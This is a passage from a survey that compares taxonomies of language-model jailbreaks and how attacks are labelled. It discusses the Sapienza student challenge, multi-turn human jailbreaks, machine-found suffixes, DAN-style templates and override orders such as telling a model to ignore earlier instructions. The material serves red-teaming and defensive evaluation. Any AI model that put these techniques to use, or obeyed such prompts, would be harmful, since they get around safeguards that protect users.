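Giarrusso and colleagues group many-example prompts, escalation and false premises under the heading "data poisoning". In most security writing, including the MLCommons taxonomy, data poisoning means corrupting the material that a model learns from in training. Giarrusso and colleagues mean corrupting the context of one conversation. The two require different access and different defences:

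| | Data poisoning in the usual sense | "Data poisoning" in Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Training data | The current prompt or conversation |
| Access needed | Some way into the training material | An ordinary chat window |
| Who is affected | Potentially everyone who uses the model | The conversation where it happens |
| Main defence | Checking data before training | Checking the whole conversation |

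The shared name "data poisoning" could cause a serious misreading. The family with that name had the highest success rate of the seven in the Sapienza challenge, but none of the students touched Minerva's training data. MLCommons lists data poisoning as outside its scope, but that exclusion doesn't cover many-example prompts. These meet the scope rules of the MLCommons tree because each is a single message, although none of the tree's eight categories names them.

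### Machine-found suffixes

A suffix attack leaves the request in plain words and adds a string of text to the end. In the best-known version, published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, a program searches for strings that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string can look like gibberish, but it works because of how a particular model's internal calculations respond to it. The model has no message to decode, so the capability threshold doesn't apply in the usual way.

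This makes suffixes fragile. Some transfer to other models, but Maple and colleagues report that attacks optimised against one model or model family don't always work on a wider range of models. An update to the target may also break them. Developers can use a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The filter should catch gibberish but will miss a suffix that reads like normal prose.

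Taxonomies differ on where suffixes belong. In the MLCommons tree they are "adversarial triggers", a kind of perturbation that is found by systematic search and meant for reuse. Giarrusso and colleagues include short trigger phrases under "lexical techniques", whether a person or a program found them. But when they labelled the Sapienza conversations, they put attacks that relied mainly on machine-found triggers in a class outside their seven families, "automatic attacks", which they call orthogonal to the taxonomy. Chu and colleagues avoid this problem because they sort attacks by how they are made, and optimisation is one of their categories.

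Automatic search can be treated as a production method because it can produce almost any strategy. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, and only two needed access to the model's weights. The other four worked from the model's outputs, and programs of that kind can write role-play, persuasion or paraphrases. Labelling all of these "automatic" would separate a machine-written persona from an identical one written by hand. It would also misdescribe the students at Sapienza, who had no time to run searches and could only copy triggers, such as suffixes, that others had published.

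A string of gibberish may have no strategy to name. A reader can't identify a persona, an argument or a code in it, so the most informative thing to record is how it was produced. Two labels, one for what the text does and one for how somebody produced it, would cover both readable attacks and gibberish. The first label could be "unknown" for gibberish. MLCommons can't do this because its rules give each attack one place and don't allow catch-all categories.

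### The seven tactics of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

Li and colleagues' 2024 dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, is a useful comparison because its labels come from professional attackers who could use as many turns as they liked. It contains 537 successful jailbreaks made up of 2,912 prompts, or between five and six prompts each on average. The company Scale AI had developed the labels over dozens of commercial testing projects. Each attacker chose the tactic that dominated their jailbreak, even if they had used several. The matches in the last column are approximate.

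| Tactic | What the attacker does | Nearest technique |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Request | Asks for the harmful content plainly | None |
| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement | Hiding harmful content in a routine task, such as summarising |
| Hidden Intention Streamline | Takes a series of harmless-looking steps that add up to a harmful request | Escalation |
| Injection | Supplies a specific input to get a particular outcome | Demanded openings and trigger phrases |
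| Obfuscation | Buries harmful content in harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data | Misspelling, rewording, encoding and distraction |
| Output Format | Asks for a particular style or format | Wrappers |
| Request Framing | Adds a fictional, urgent or emotional context | Fiction and persuasion |

Some of these labels are very broad. Obfuscation covers techniques that Giarrusso and colleagues divide between two families, and Request Framing combines fiction with persuasion. Only Hidden Intention Streamline describes how a conversation develops. The other six could apply to a single message, although about 92% of the successful attacks on requests from HarmBench, a public test set, took more than one turn.

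A single label can leave out parts of an attack. In one published example, the attacker asked for accurate health information, then asked the model to reverse it in a second message written in look-alike characters. The attack was labeled Obfuscation, which describes the characters but omits the reversal and the harmless first turn that made it possible.

Direct Request is even less informative. Attackers chose it for 228 of the 685 successful attacks on HarmBench requests, more than any other tactic. At most about 57 of the 685 attacks took a single turn, so at least about 170 of the direct requests came in longer conversations. The label doesn't record what the other turns contributed. The attacker may have built up to the request, repeated it, or asked for more detail after a partial answer.

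### Why MLCommons leaves out conversations

MLCommons excludes attacks that span several turns from both its taxonomy and its 2026 benchmark. Maple and colleagues accept that these attacks are an important threat in practice. They exclude them because such attacks depend on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, which makes them difficult to label and to test under controlled conditions.

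A conversation that begins with a persona, continues with an emotional appeal and ends with a request for code has no obvious single place in a tree of categories. Comparing models fairly is also difficult, because every model should receive the same attack, but an adaptive attacker responds differently to each one. SafeDialBench avoids this second problem by replaying recorded dialogues, but this gives models a history that they didn't write.

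The exclusion leaves out gradual escalation, building trust, and trying again after a refusal. Results from Li and colleagues in 2024 suggest that this could matter a great deal. They tested human attackers on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model. On three of these versions, people succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of 240 requests. The success rates for six automated single-turn attacks were 8%, 10% and 68%, even when a request counted as a success if any one of the six worked.

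However, the two sides differed in more than the number of turns. The human attackers were experienced and had up to half an hour each, and when one only partly succeeded on a request, a second started afresh on it. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison. They suggest a further experiment that limits human attackers to a single turn, which would separate the effect of conversation from the effect of human skill.

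Cisco (2026) made a more direct comparison by testing 15 closed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It used the same test set-up and sets of prompts for all of them. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the two success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that standard tests miss something. Part of any increase may also come from persistence, because a conversation gives an attacker several chances and a single prompt gives only one.

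Three Amazon Nova models, however, were less vulnerable over several turns than in one. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all the models tested, about 8%, despite a fairly high single-turn rate. Adding a fixed amount to a model's single-turn rate therefore does not reliably predict its multi-turn rate. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

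Other testers already include conversations. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, used both single-prompt and conversational attacks on eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them. Gray Swan uses both in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which cover 54 models. MLCommons says its limits are those of the current release, not of the project. But adding conversations would require more than a new branch on the tree, because the tree sorts attacks by how someone alters a single prompt, and an escalating conversation may contain no altered prompt.

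## Where categories overlap and how attacks get a label

Single prompts can be as hard to classify as conversations, because many prompts fit several categories at once. Annotators then need a rule for which categories to record, and that rule affects every count and success rate calculated from the labels.

### Why one prompt fits several categories

Attackers often combine techniques. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) describes a program in which one language model rewrites harmful requests to get them past another. On its first attempt, the rewriting model must combine at least three of six methods.

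Categories can also overlap when a list mixes levels. AutoAdv uses 28 categories, including a topic ("legal exploration"), a format ("specific format") and a motive ("harm reduction"). An ordinary request for a table of legal limits on a pesticide, made to prevent accidents, fits all three. Maple and colleagues find a similar fault in earlier surveys, which list broad risk labels beside narrow descriptions of techniques.

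Sometimes two categories describe the same act. In the scheme by Giarrusso and colleagues, "distractor instructions" combine innocuous and deceptive objectives, while "objective juxtaposition" combines legitimate objectives with harmful ones. The definitions are hard to tell apart, yet the scheme puts distractor instructions in the cognitive overload family and objective juxtaposition in the goal-conflicting family. The intended difference seems to be the attack's effect on the model, which is distraction in one case and a conflict between goals in the other, but an annotator can't see either effect in the text.

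Imagining the prompt with one part deleted can show whether two labels describe two techniques or one. If a prompt contains a persona and some Base64, the Base64 remains when the persona is deleted, so the attacker combined two techniques. If deleting a harmless task removes the grounds for both "distractor instructions" and "objective juxtaposition", the prompt had one technique with two names. Recording more labels helps only with real combinations. Duplicate names need to be merged, and categories at different levels need separate questions. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records a risk category, an application domain and an attack type for every prompt, so nobody has to choose between "finance" and "persuasion".

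### One label for the dominant mechanism

MLCommons' single-label rule labels each attack only by its dominant mechanism, which helps a test team balance its sample. If a prompt could count as both role-play and a wrapper, a set with fifty of each could contain anywhere from fifty to a hundred prompts. Maple and colleagues also expect annotators to agree closely under the rule. Annotators get a definition, inclusion and exclusion cues, and at least one example for each leaf category.

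The rule records only a prompt's dominant technique and leaves out prompts that don't have one. A model could therefore resist attacks in every category of the tree and still be vulnerable to prompts that combine several techniques evenly.

It can be hard to decide which technique dominates in a prompt. Maple and colleagues say that a prompt's category depends only on its observable properties, but they also classify each prompt by the main mechanism that gets the unsafe request past the safeguards, which can't be determined from the text. Suppose a persona and a JSON wrapper each succeed 20% of the time alone and 60% of the time together, so that neither dominates. If the persona stops working on the next version of the model, the wrapper becomes dominant even though the prompt is the same.

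Annotators who can't run such tests will probably label an attack by its longest or most conspicuous part. That favors a persona, which can fill a page, over a demand that the reply begin with particular words, which takes half a line.

The MLCommons tree has a family called Composition & Ordering for attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt are arranged or combined, such as alternating safe and unsafe passages. But every prompt with more than one part has some arrangement, so an annotator in doubt could easily use this family as a catch-all, which the rules forbid.

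### Several labels

Giarrusso and colleagues instead let annotators record several techniques for each conversation. Of their 1,364 conversations, 110 used no technique, which leaves 1,254. The conversations listed under the seven families add up to 2,296, and the separate class for automatic attacks adds 51:

(2,296 + 51) ÷ 1,254 = 2,347 ÷ 1,254 ≈ 1.9 labels per conversation

This average understates the number of techniques, because two techniques from the same family count as one label. It could also overstate how often students combined techniques in a single prompt. The labels cover whole conversations, which average about three adversarial prompts each, and a student may have dropped one technique after a refusal and tried another.

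Recording every technique used in a conversation lets researchers check whether a technique works by itself. Benign context framing appeared alone in 51 conversations and with other techniques in 240, so studying it only in isolation would miss more than four-fifths of its use.

Researchers can also check claims about particular combinations, which they could not do if each conversation had only one label. For example, objective juxtaposition apparently added nothing to prefix injection, although Giarrusso and colleagues call the two the most effective pair. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. Prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of all the combined attacks that used it, or about 19 of 61. Without the 20 conversations that also used objective juxtaposition, it succeeded in 13 of about 41, or 32%.

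The drawback is that a success can count more than once. The 178 successful conversations that used at least one technique appear 323 times in the figures for families and automatic attacks. A successful conversation with an emotional appeal and a fictional story counts as a success for both families, even if the appeal made no difference.

Annotators also need to decide how prominent a technique must be before they record it. Many prompts mention a deadline or say "please". An annotator who marks each of these as persuasion will find far more prompts that combine techniques than one who marks only serious appeals, and the two will report different success rates for persuasion from the same conversations.

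### A hybrid class

Wu and colleagues use eight attack types and a ninth called "Compositional / Hybrid Attacks". They had a language model classify prompts from existing datasets, with instructions to return exactly one attack type and no explanation. This produced about 100,000 training examples for a second model, which writes new attack prompts of a requested type.

With a hybrid class, annotators don't have to guess which technique dominates a mixed prompt, and the prompt stays in the dataset without being counted twice. The other classes should also be purer, because the success rate for prefix injection, for example, would no longer include prompts that worked because of a persona. The share of hybrids also indicates how well a list of single techniques describes what attackers do. If 60% of attacks were hybrids, the list would describe it poorly.

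The hybrid label doesn't record which techniques an attack combines. An attack that combines a persona with Base64 and one that combines an emotional appeal with a demand that the reply begin a certain way would both be hybrids, though they share no technique and may need different defences. When Wu and colleagues ask their generator for a hybrid, the label doesn't specify which techniques to combine.

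Their definition is also narrower than the name suggests, because it describes pieces that each look harmless alone. A blatant order to ignore the rules, followed by a coded request, combines two techniques but doesn't fit that description well.

A hybrid class also doesn't help when two of the named types cover the same act. Wu and colleagues illustrate "Persuasion & Deception" with a question about tax fraud presented as research for a compliance report. The example fits "Scenario Nesting" equally well, because their definition of that type includes educational and administrative scenarios. Calling the attack a hybrid would be wrong, since the attacker used only one disguise.

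### A worked example

Suppose a user claims to be a fire-safety inspector with a report due within the hour. The user asks the model to complete a partly filled JSON form, where one blank field amounts to the seed request, and tells it to begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement.

| Rule | What the annotator records | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant mechanism (MLCommons) | Wrappers and schemas, if the form seems to matter most; if nothing dominates, the prompt is out of scope | The inspector's story and the demanded opening |
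| Several labels (Giarrusso and colleagues) | Authority-based persuasion, urgency-based persuasion, embedded prompting and prefix injection | Which technique mattered, and how they fit together |
| Hybrid class (Wu and colleagues) | Compositional / Hybrid Attack | The names of all the techniques |

An annotator using the MLCommons tree could reasonably prefer content framing and deception because of the inspector's story. Choosing between the form and the demanded opening matters less, because Maple and colleagues class both wrappers and steering the start of an answer as encoding and formatting tricks, so two annotators who chose different leaves could still agree on the family. Under the rule that allows several labels, the four techniques would get three family labels, because authority and urgency are both persuasion.

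*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) labels each technique by its role in the attack. A core strategy carries the harmful request and could work as an attack on its own. Augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, support the attack without carrying the request. Transformations change how the content is expressed, for example by encoding it, and follow-ups are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply. In the inspector's prompt, the form would be the core strategy and the claimed job would be an augmentation.

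This replaces the question of which technique dominates with the easier question of which part contains the request. The answer is less clear when the request is in plain words next to a persona, an appeal and a list of rules. Labelling was also easier for Timm and colleagues than for most annotators because they assembled their attacks from known parts, whereas someone labelling a prompt from a forum has to work out what the parts are.

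### Labels from keywords

AutoAdv labels attacks with almost no human judgement. After each successful jailbreak, the program searches the prompt for words on 28 lists and records every category with a match. This takes few resources, and the same prompt always gets the same labels.

The lists themselves create overlap. "Academic" triggers both educational framing and research context, and "scenario" triggers both hypothetical scenario and roleplaying. "Context" is on three lists. Some everyday words trigger a label too, such as "but" for the "confusion technique" and "first", "then" or "next" for "multi-stage". Here is a harmless request:

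*For an academic paper on 1789, first describe the scenario in Paris, but keep the context brief.*

The history question would get nine of the 28 labels, including roleplaying. But a prompt that began by telling the model it was a retired burglar would contain none of the roleplaying keywords, which include "character", "role" and "fiction". Counting labels would make the history question look like a complicated attack and would miss the burglar persona.

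These errors affect the program's later attacks. The program bases 30% of a technique's rank on how often the technique appears in successful prompts, and it suggests the top five to the model that rewrites requests. A category triggered by "but" therefore rises in the ranking even if it had nothing to do with those successes. Reddy and colleagues label only the successful prompts, so the labels can't show whether failed prompts contain "but" just as often.

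### Whether annotators agree

With human annotators, the obvious check is to have two people label the same prompts independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

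Suppose two raters each use label A for 60 of 100 prompts and label B for 40, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both would choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.52:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction matters most for rare techniques, because raters can agree on most prompts while having no shared idea of what the technique is. If each rater marks 5 prompts in 100 as "token splitting", but never the same ones, they still agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is about −0.05.

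Agreement between annotators is harder to calculate when a prompt can have several labels. Researchers can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and report one kappa for each. The separate kappas also show which categories annotators apply inconsistently, whereas a single average for the whole taxonomy could hide a pair of categories that they constantly confuse.

Jailbreak researchers do publish agreement figures, but some of these measure agreement about responses rather than attack categories. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 0.86 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters. Its three annotators judged whether responses completely answered malicious questions. In the October benchmark, Maple and colleagues found higher agreement than they had expected among human raters, who were also judging responses. Raters can agree that a response is dangerous but disagree about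 whether role-play or persuasion produced it.

Giarrusso and colleagues don't report how well annotators agreed on the technique labels themselves, although all their counts and success rates by family depend on those labels. Maple and colleagues designed the single-label rule to produce high agreement and expect that it will. Testing whether it does would require independent annotators and a set of prompts that includes awkward cases. Leaving out prompts with no dominant technique would make agreement look better than it is on attacks in general.

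In the Sapienza study, Giarrusso and colleagues compared human labels with GPT-5's. They gave GPT-5 successful jailbreak conversations without the final reply and asked it to name the techniques likely to make the target model comply. On average, it identified 22% of the human annotators' family labels without seeing the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the narrower categories one level down, the figures were 14% and 20%.

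These percentages are low, but they don't measure agreement the way kappa does. They don't count any extra labels that GPT-5 added, and they treat the human labels as correct. The task may also explain part of the gap, since GPT-5 had to name techniques likely to work, while the annotators recorded techniques that were present. GPT-5's performance is hard to judge without knowing how many of one person's labels another person would find.

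Poor agreement between annotators can also distort measured success rates. Suppose persuasion succeeds on 30% of 100 prompts and fictional framing on 10% of another 100. If annotators give a random fifth of each group the other label, the measured rates become 26% and 14%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Two copies of AutoAdv's keyword program would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both would wrongly label the question about Paris as roleplaying.

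### The arithmetic of combination

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. With 50 techniques, ignoring order:

- pairs: (50 × 49) ÷ 2 = 1,225
- triples: (50 × 49 × 48) ÷ 6 = 19,600

A taxonomy with a separate category for each pair and triple of 50 labels would need 20,825 categories, too many to learn or apply. Giving an attack several labels covers the same combinations with only 50 names. Classifying each attack by several separate questions also reduces the number of names needed. Wu and colleagues use nine attack types, twelve risk categories and ten domains, which could make 1,080 combinations, but an annotator has to know only 31 names.

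Collecting enough examples is harder than naming the combinations. Twenty test prompts for each pair would mean 24,500 prompts, and twenty for each triple would mean 392,000. The scheme by Giarrusso and colleagues has 31 second-level techniques, which make 465 pairs, and they have only 1,254 conversations to cover them all. Their most effective pair appeared in only 20 conversations. If those conversations are treated as independent trials, 6 successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Choosing the best of many pairs also favours pairs whose success rate was high by chance.

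Timm and colleagues have 67 techniques, made up of 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. If an attack uses one core strategy, any set of augmentations and at most one transformation, the number of possibilities before adding follow-ups is:

23 × 2²¹ × 18 ≈ 868 million

Some of these combinations make no sense. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at more than 100 million, and they tested 1,500, or less than 0.002%.

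This space is too large to test completely, but finding a successful attack is easier than its size suggests. Of the 1,500 attacks, Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random and chose the other 500 with guidance from experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). Neither set included a universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

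The experts concentrated on a small set of effective techniques, while the random search included many that added little or made the attack worse. A benchmark that samples combinations at random may therefore mostly test ones that a competent attacker would never try.

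## How well the categories fit attacks people really make

A taxonomy fits real attacks well if few attacks fall outside its categories, different people give the same attack the same label, and the categories stay usable as attackers change their methods. A single category called "tricks" would cover every attack, and annotators would always agree on the label, but it would not distinguish one attack from another. Narrower categories record more about an attack, but more attacks fall outside them and they go out of date sooner.

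The size of the residual also depends on whether prompts or distinct attacks are counted. Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 prompts, 950 are copies of ten well-known templates and the other 50 are one-offs that fit no category. The residual is then 5% of the prompts but 50 of the 60 distinct attacks, or 83%. The first figure is more useful to a company that wants to stop most current attacks, and the second to one worried about which one-off people will copy next.

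### The Sapienza challenge

Few studies have labelled a whole set of human attacks by technique and published the counts. The Sapienza challenge did both. Its 48 master's students came from a course about AI and robotics, and each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The organisers put them in groups and assigned them tasks from three areas:

- **Data:** getting the model to show gender bias, show ethnic bias or violate someone's privacy.
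- **The model:** getting information that could cause physical harm, getting information that could cause other harm, or making the model state falsehoods.
- **Infrastructure:** breaking an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt, revealing a hidden word, or extracting parts of the system prompt itself.

For the infrastructure tasks, the organisers added explicit prohibitions to the system prompt. The students wrote mostly in Italian. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and Giarrusso and colleagues labelled them by hand.

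| Label | Conversations | Share of all 1,364 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 51.0% |
| Goal-conflicting attacks | 624 | 45.7% |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | 289 | 21.2% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% |
| Data poisoning (within the conversation) | 198 | 14.5% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% |
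| Automatic attacks | 51 | 3.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a conversation could have several labels. In attacks that combined techniques, role-play was the most common, with 331 uses, 240 of which told the model to play another AI. Orders to ignore earlier instructions came next, with 244 uses.

The tasks probably affected these frequencies. In three of the nine, students had to defeat rules in a system prompt, and the obvious way to do that is to tell the model to ignore those rules. A challenge with only the other six tasks might have produced far fewer goal-conflicting attacks.

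In the 110 conversations without a technique, the students simply asked for what they wanted, so these conversations aren't part of the residual. It is less clear whether the 51 automatic attacks, which relied mainly on published machine-found triggers, should count, because Giarrusso and colleagues kept them outside the seven families. If they do, the residual is 51 of the 1,254 conversations that used a technique, or 4.1%.

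That figure depends on how the 51 conversations were classified. Putting them under "lexical techniques", which already covers machine-found triggers, would have reduced the residual to zero and made the encoding family more than a third larger. Either way, the small residual is weak evidence that the taxonomy fits real attacks, because Giarrusso and colleagues had refined it on attacks from the same challenge.

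### What students can show about real attackers

Many people who share jailbreaks online are also amateurs. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced the jailbreak prompts they collected to 803 user accounts, 78.7% of which had shared only one prompt. The Sapienza students may be a reasonable stand-in for this casual majority, who try a story or a persona, borrow a template and soon stop.

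Students working for two hours are a poor stand-in for persistent attackers. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A student with two hours can't do that, run thousands of automated attempts, or spend several weeks learning which requests a filter tends to miss.

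*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which a few skilled participants appear to have disproportionately influenced the results. Entrants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. If jailbreaks spread the same way, the most common techniques in a collection may reflect the preferences of a few people whose prompts others copied.

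The Sapienza sample is also smaller than the number of conversations makes it look. The 1,364 conversations came from 48 students on one course, and Giarrusso and colleagues call them "branches", which suggests that some share their opening turns. Counting students is safer, because each one counts only once. Of the 48, 36 used benign context framing, such as presenting a request as academic research. A more varied group would also help. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu and colleagues studied how 92 people of varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks.

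The target was also unusual: a small model, which may fail to decode a cipher that a larger one could read, so students may have had little reason to persist with encoding. Attackers facing a strong model with a separate guardrail might use encoding much more, or give up on simple personas. The challenge shows that novices can produce attacks from all seven families in an afternoon, but the 51% share that used impersonation or fiction may not hold for jailbreaks in general.

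### Naming the techniques in successful attacks

If the categories describe recognisable features of an attack, a capable reader should be able to identify them. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5's labels with the annotators' on 91 successful conversations. GPT-5 labelled the techniques once without the taxonomy and once with it. The test left out the infrastructure tasks because it was hard to judge whether someone asking for a hidden word had malicious intent.

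The measure was recall, the share of the annotators' labels that GPT-5 also gave:

recall = correct labels given by GPT-5 ÷ all labels recorded by the annotators

Suppose the annotators recorded role-play, urgency and a demanded opening, and GPT-5 answered "role-play" and "Base64". It found one label out of three, so its recall is 0.33. The average results were:

| Level of the taxonomy | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
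|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Second level, such as role-play | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Third level, such as playing another AI | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Giving GPT-5 the taxonomy helped slightly at every level. At the family level, the gain was about six more correct labels across the 91 conversations, assuming these had as many labels each as the challenge's other successful attacks. GPT-5 still missed about three-quarters of the family labels, but it was much better at the simpler task of detecting a jailbreak attempt.

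Recall was higher at the third level than at the second, which is odd because anyone who recognises a subtype should also recognise its type. This may be because only some techniques have subtypes, so the third-level average may cover fewer and easier cases.

Recall also ignores wrong answers. In the example above, the wrong answer "Base64" did not lower GPT-5's recall. It would lower precision, the share of the labels given that are correct, which here is one out of two. Judged by recall alone, a reader who named all seven families every time would score perfectly at that level.

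Across all the successful conversations from the challenge, 105 of the 323 family and automatic labels are for impersonation and fiction. A program that always gave this one answer would find 33% of the labels, while GPT-5 found 26% when given the taxonomy. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5's test used a subset of the conversations and averaged the recall for each. Still, it shows that a recall of 0.26 is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could tell the families apart.

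Giarrusso and colleagues preferred recall because a missed attack lets a harmful request through, while a false alarm only blocks a harmless one. That argument is reasonable for a detector that decides whom to block, but it applies less well here, since all 91 conversations were successful attacks and a wrong technique label couldn't have blocked an innocent user.

The two columns are also hard to compare because GPT-5 named techniques differently in each condition. Without the taxonomy, it described them in its own words, and the researchers matched each description to the closest category. They had to decide, for instance, whether "building trust" meant emotional persuasion or gradual escalation. With the taxonomy, GPT-5 could use the official names, so some of the improvement may come from using the expected vocabulary rather than from understanding the attacks better. The baseline could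 also be too high or too low, depending on how strictly the researchers matched descriptions to categories.

The matching also discarded evidence about fit. If GPT-5 had described a technique that the taxonomy lacked, the description would still have been assigned to the closest category. Allowing a "no match" answer and reporting how often it occurred would have given an independent estimate of the share of techniques that fit no category.

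### Prompts found in the wild

Prompts that people wrote for their own purposes are a harder test of the categories than prompts from a classroom challenge, because no organiser set the tasks. Shen and colleagues found their 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets.

Most of the 11 largest groups, out of 131, use familiar ideas. The "Basic" group consists of DAN and close variants. "Advanced" adds a claim that developer mode is on, an order to ignore earlier instructions and a demand that the model make up an answer if it doesn't know one. "Opposite" has one character who answers normally and another who contradicts the first. "Virtualization" puts the attack inside a fictional machine. Earlier categories for personas, fiction, overrides and claimed permission cover nearly all of these techniques.

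The "Toxic" group fits less well. Its prompts require swearing in every sentence, which describes the output Shen and colleagues saw more than how a prompt gets past a refusal. An annotator might find a persona in many of these prompts and label that instead, but the label would then omit the swearing requirement that distinguishes the group.

The other 120 groups have no names. About 91% of all the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small group appeared on only two sources. Shen and colleagues tested a sample of 129 prompts from the small groups on an early version of GPT-3.5. These prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for prompts from the large groups. After OpenAI updated the model in November 2023, the success rates fell to 16% for the small groups and 10% for the large ones, but three prompts from the small groups still worked more than 80% of the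 time. Categories based only on popular templates could therefore miss attacks that still work after an update.

For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang and colleagues used logs of ordinary chatbot conversations, which also include attacks that users never posted publicly. They read about 200 adversarial prompts and listed 35 tactics by hand. They then used GPT-4 to search 16,854 prompts for these tactics and new ones. It identified 105,438 uses, about six per prompt, which software grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. The 20 most common made up only a small fraction of the total.

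The 35 tactics equal less than 1% of the 5,688 counted, but this probably understates their coverage, because 5,688 is a count of descriptions and the method divides techniques finely. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to 398 prompts made with Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method, which has only forty techniques, it found 118 distinct tactics. Some of the extra tactics may have been real features that the rewriting added by accident, but the method still seems to produce about three tactics for each one that a person would list. Dividing 5,688 by three leaves about 1,900, still far more than any taxonomy includes, so over-splitting doesn't explain the whole gap.

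Another possible explanation is that the tactics Jiang and colleagues present as previously undocumented are new techniques within existing families. One example is disguising harm as humour, which Yu and colleagues had called a "joking pretext" in another 2024 study. Another is blaming the model in advance for not complying, which fits the coercive persuasion category in the taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues. The third, putting a content warning before the harmful material, has no obvious category, though an annotator could argue for benign context framing. Published taxonomies probably cover most real-world prompts at the family level, but far fewer at the level of detail needed to write a filter.

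The list of 35 also has problems. It includes asking politely, which is hardly a way around a safeguard, and playing a sexual character, which combines a technique with the content the user wants. The second entry does reflect how people were using chatbots, since many of the examples from real users ask for erotic or offensive fiction, while benchmarks concentrate on weapons and cybercrime. Someone who wants an explicit story has an obvious reason to give the model a character, so role-play would be common in these logs even if it were useless for getting dangerous instructions.

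Both collections also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues relied mainly on tags from the people who posted the prompts, then had three people check a sample of 400. The three agreed almost perfectly on which prompts were jailbreaks (Fleiss' kappa 0.925). Yet Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, judged the labels in Shen's collection inaccurate and relabelled the prompts by hand before using them. Neither team tested whether people agree on which technique a prompt uses. If researchers can disagree about which prompts belong in the collection, the share that fits a taxonomy is also uncertain.

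Jiang and colleagues started with single-turn conversations in which an automatic moderation tool had flagged either the user's prompt or the model's reply, and kept the prompts that drew a harmful response from a lightly trained model. Their collection therefore leaves out attacks the tool missed and attacks that took several turns. Multi-turn attacks may well need categories that no single prompt would suggest.

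### Newer collections and newer attacks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 analyse real prompts or build on them, but their attacks are often older than the publication date suggests.

| Collection | Source of the attacks | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues, 2025 | Jailbreaks shared online from February to December 2023 | Jailbreak or harmless |
| Creo and colleagues, 2025 | Six existing datasets with 2.2 million conversations | Whether the user and the model were toxic |
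| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | 912 strategies from the WildTeaming project's dataset | Type of cyberattack requested |

None of the three labels prompts by technique, so none can give a residual directly. Piet and colleagues come closest to showing how attacks change. They trained a detector on the first month of their data and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The prompts had changed, but the change may only have been in wording. A detector can miss a new version of DAN that still belongs in the same category as the old one. Testing whether the categories had also become outdated would require labeling the missed prompts by technique and counting those that fit no category.

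Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. They conclude that users' sophistication has levelled off. If so, a modest set of categories might remain useful for a long time.

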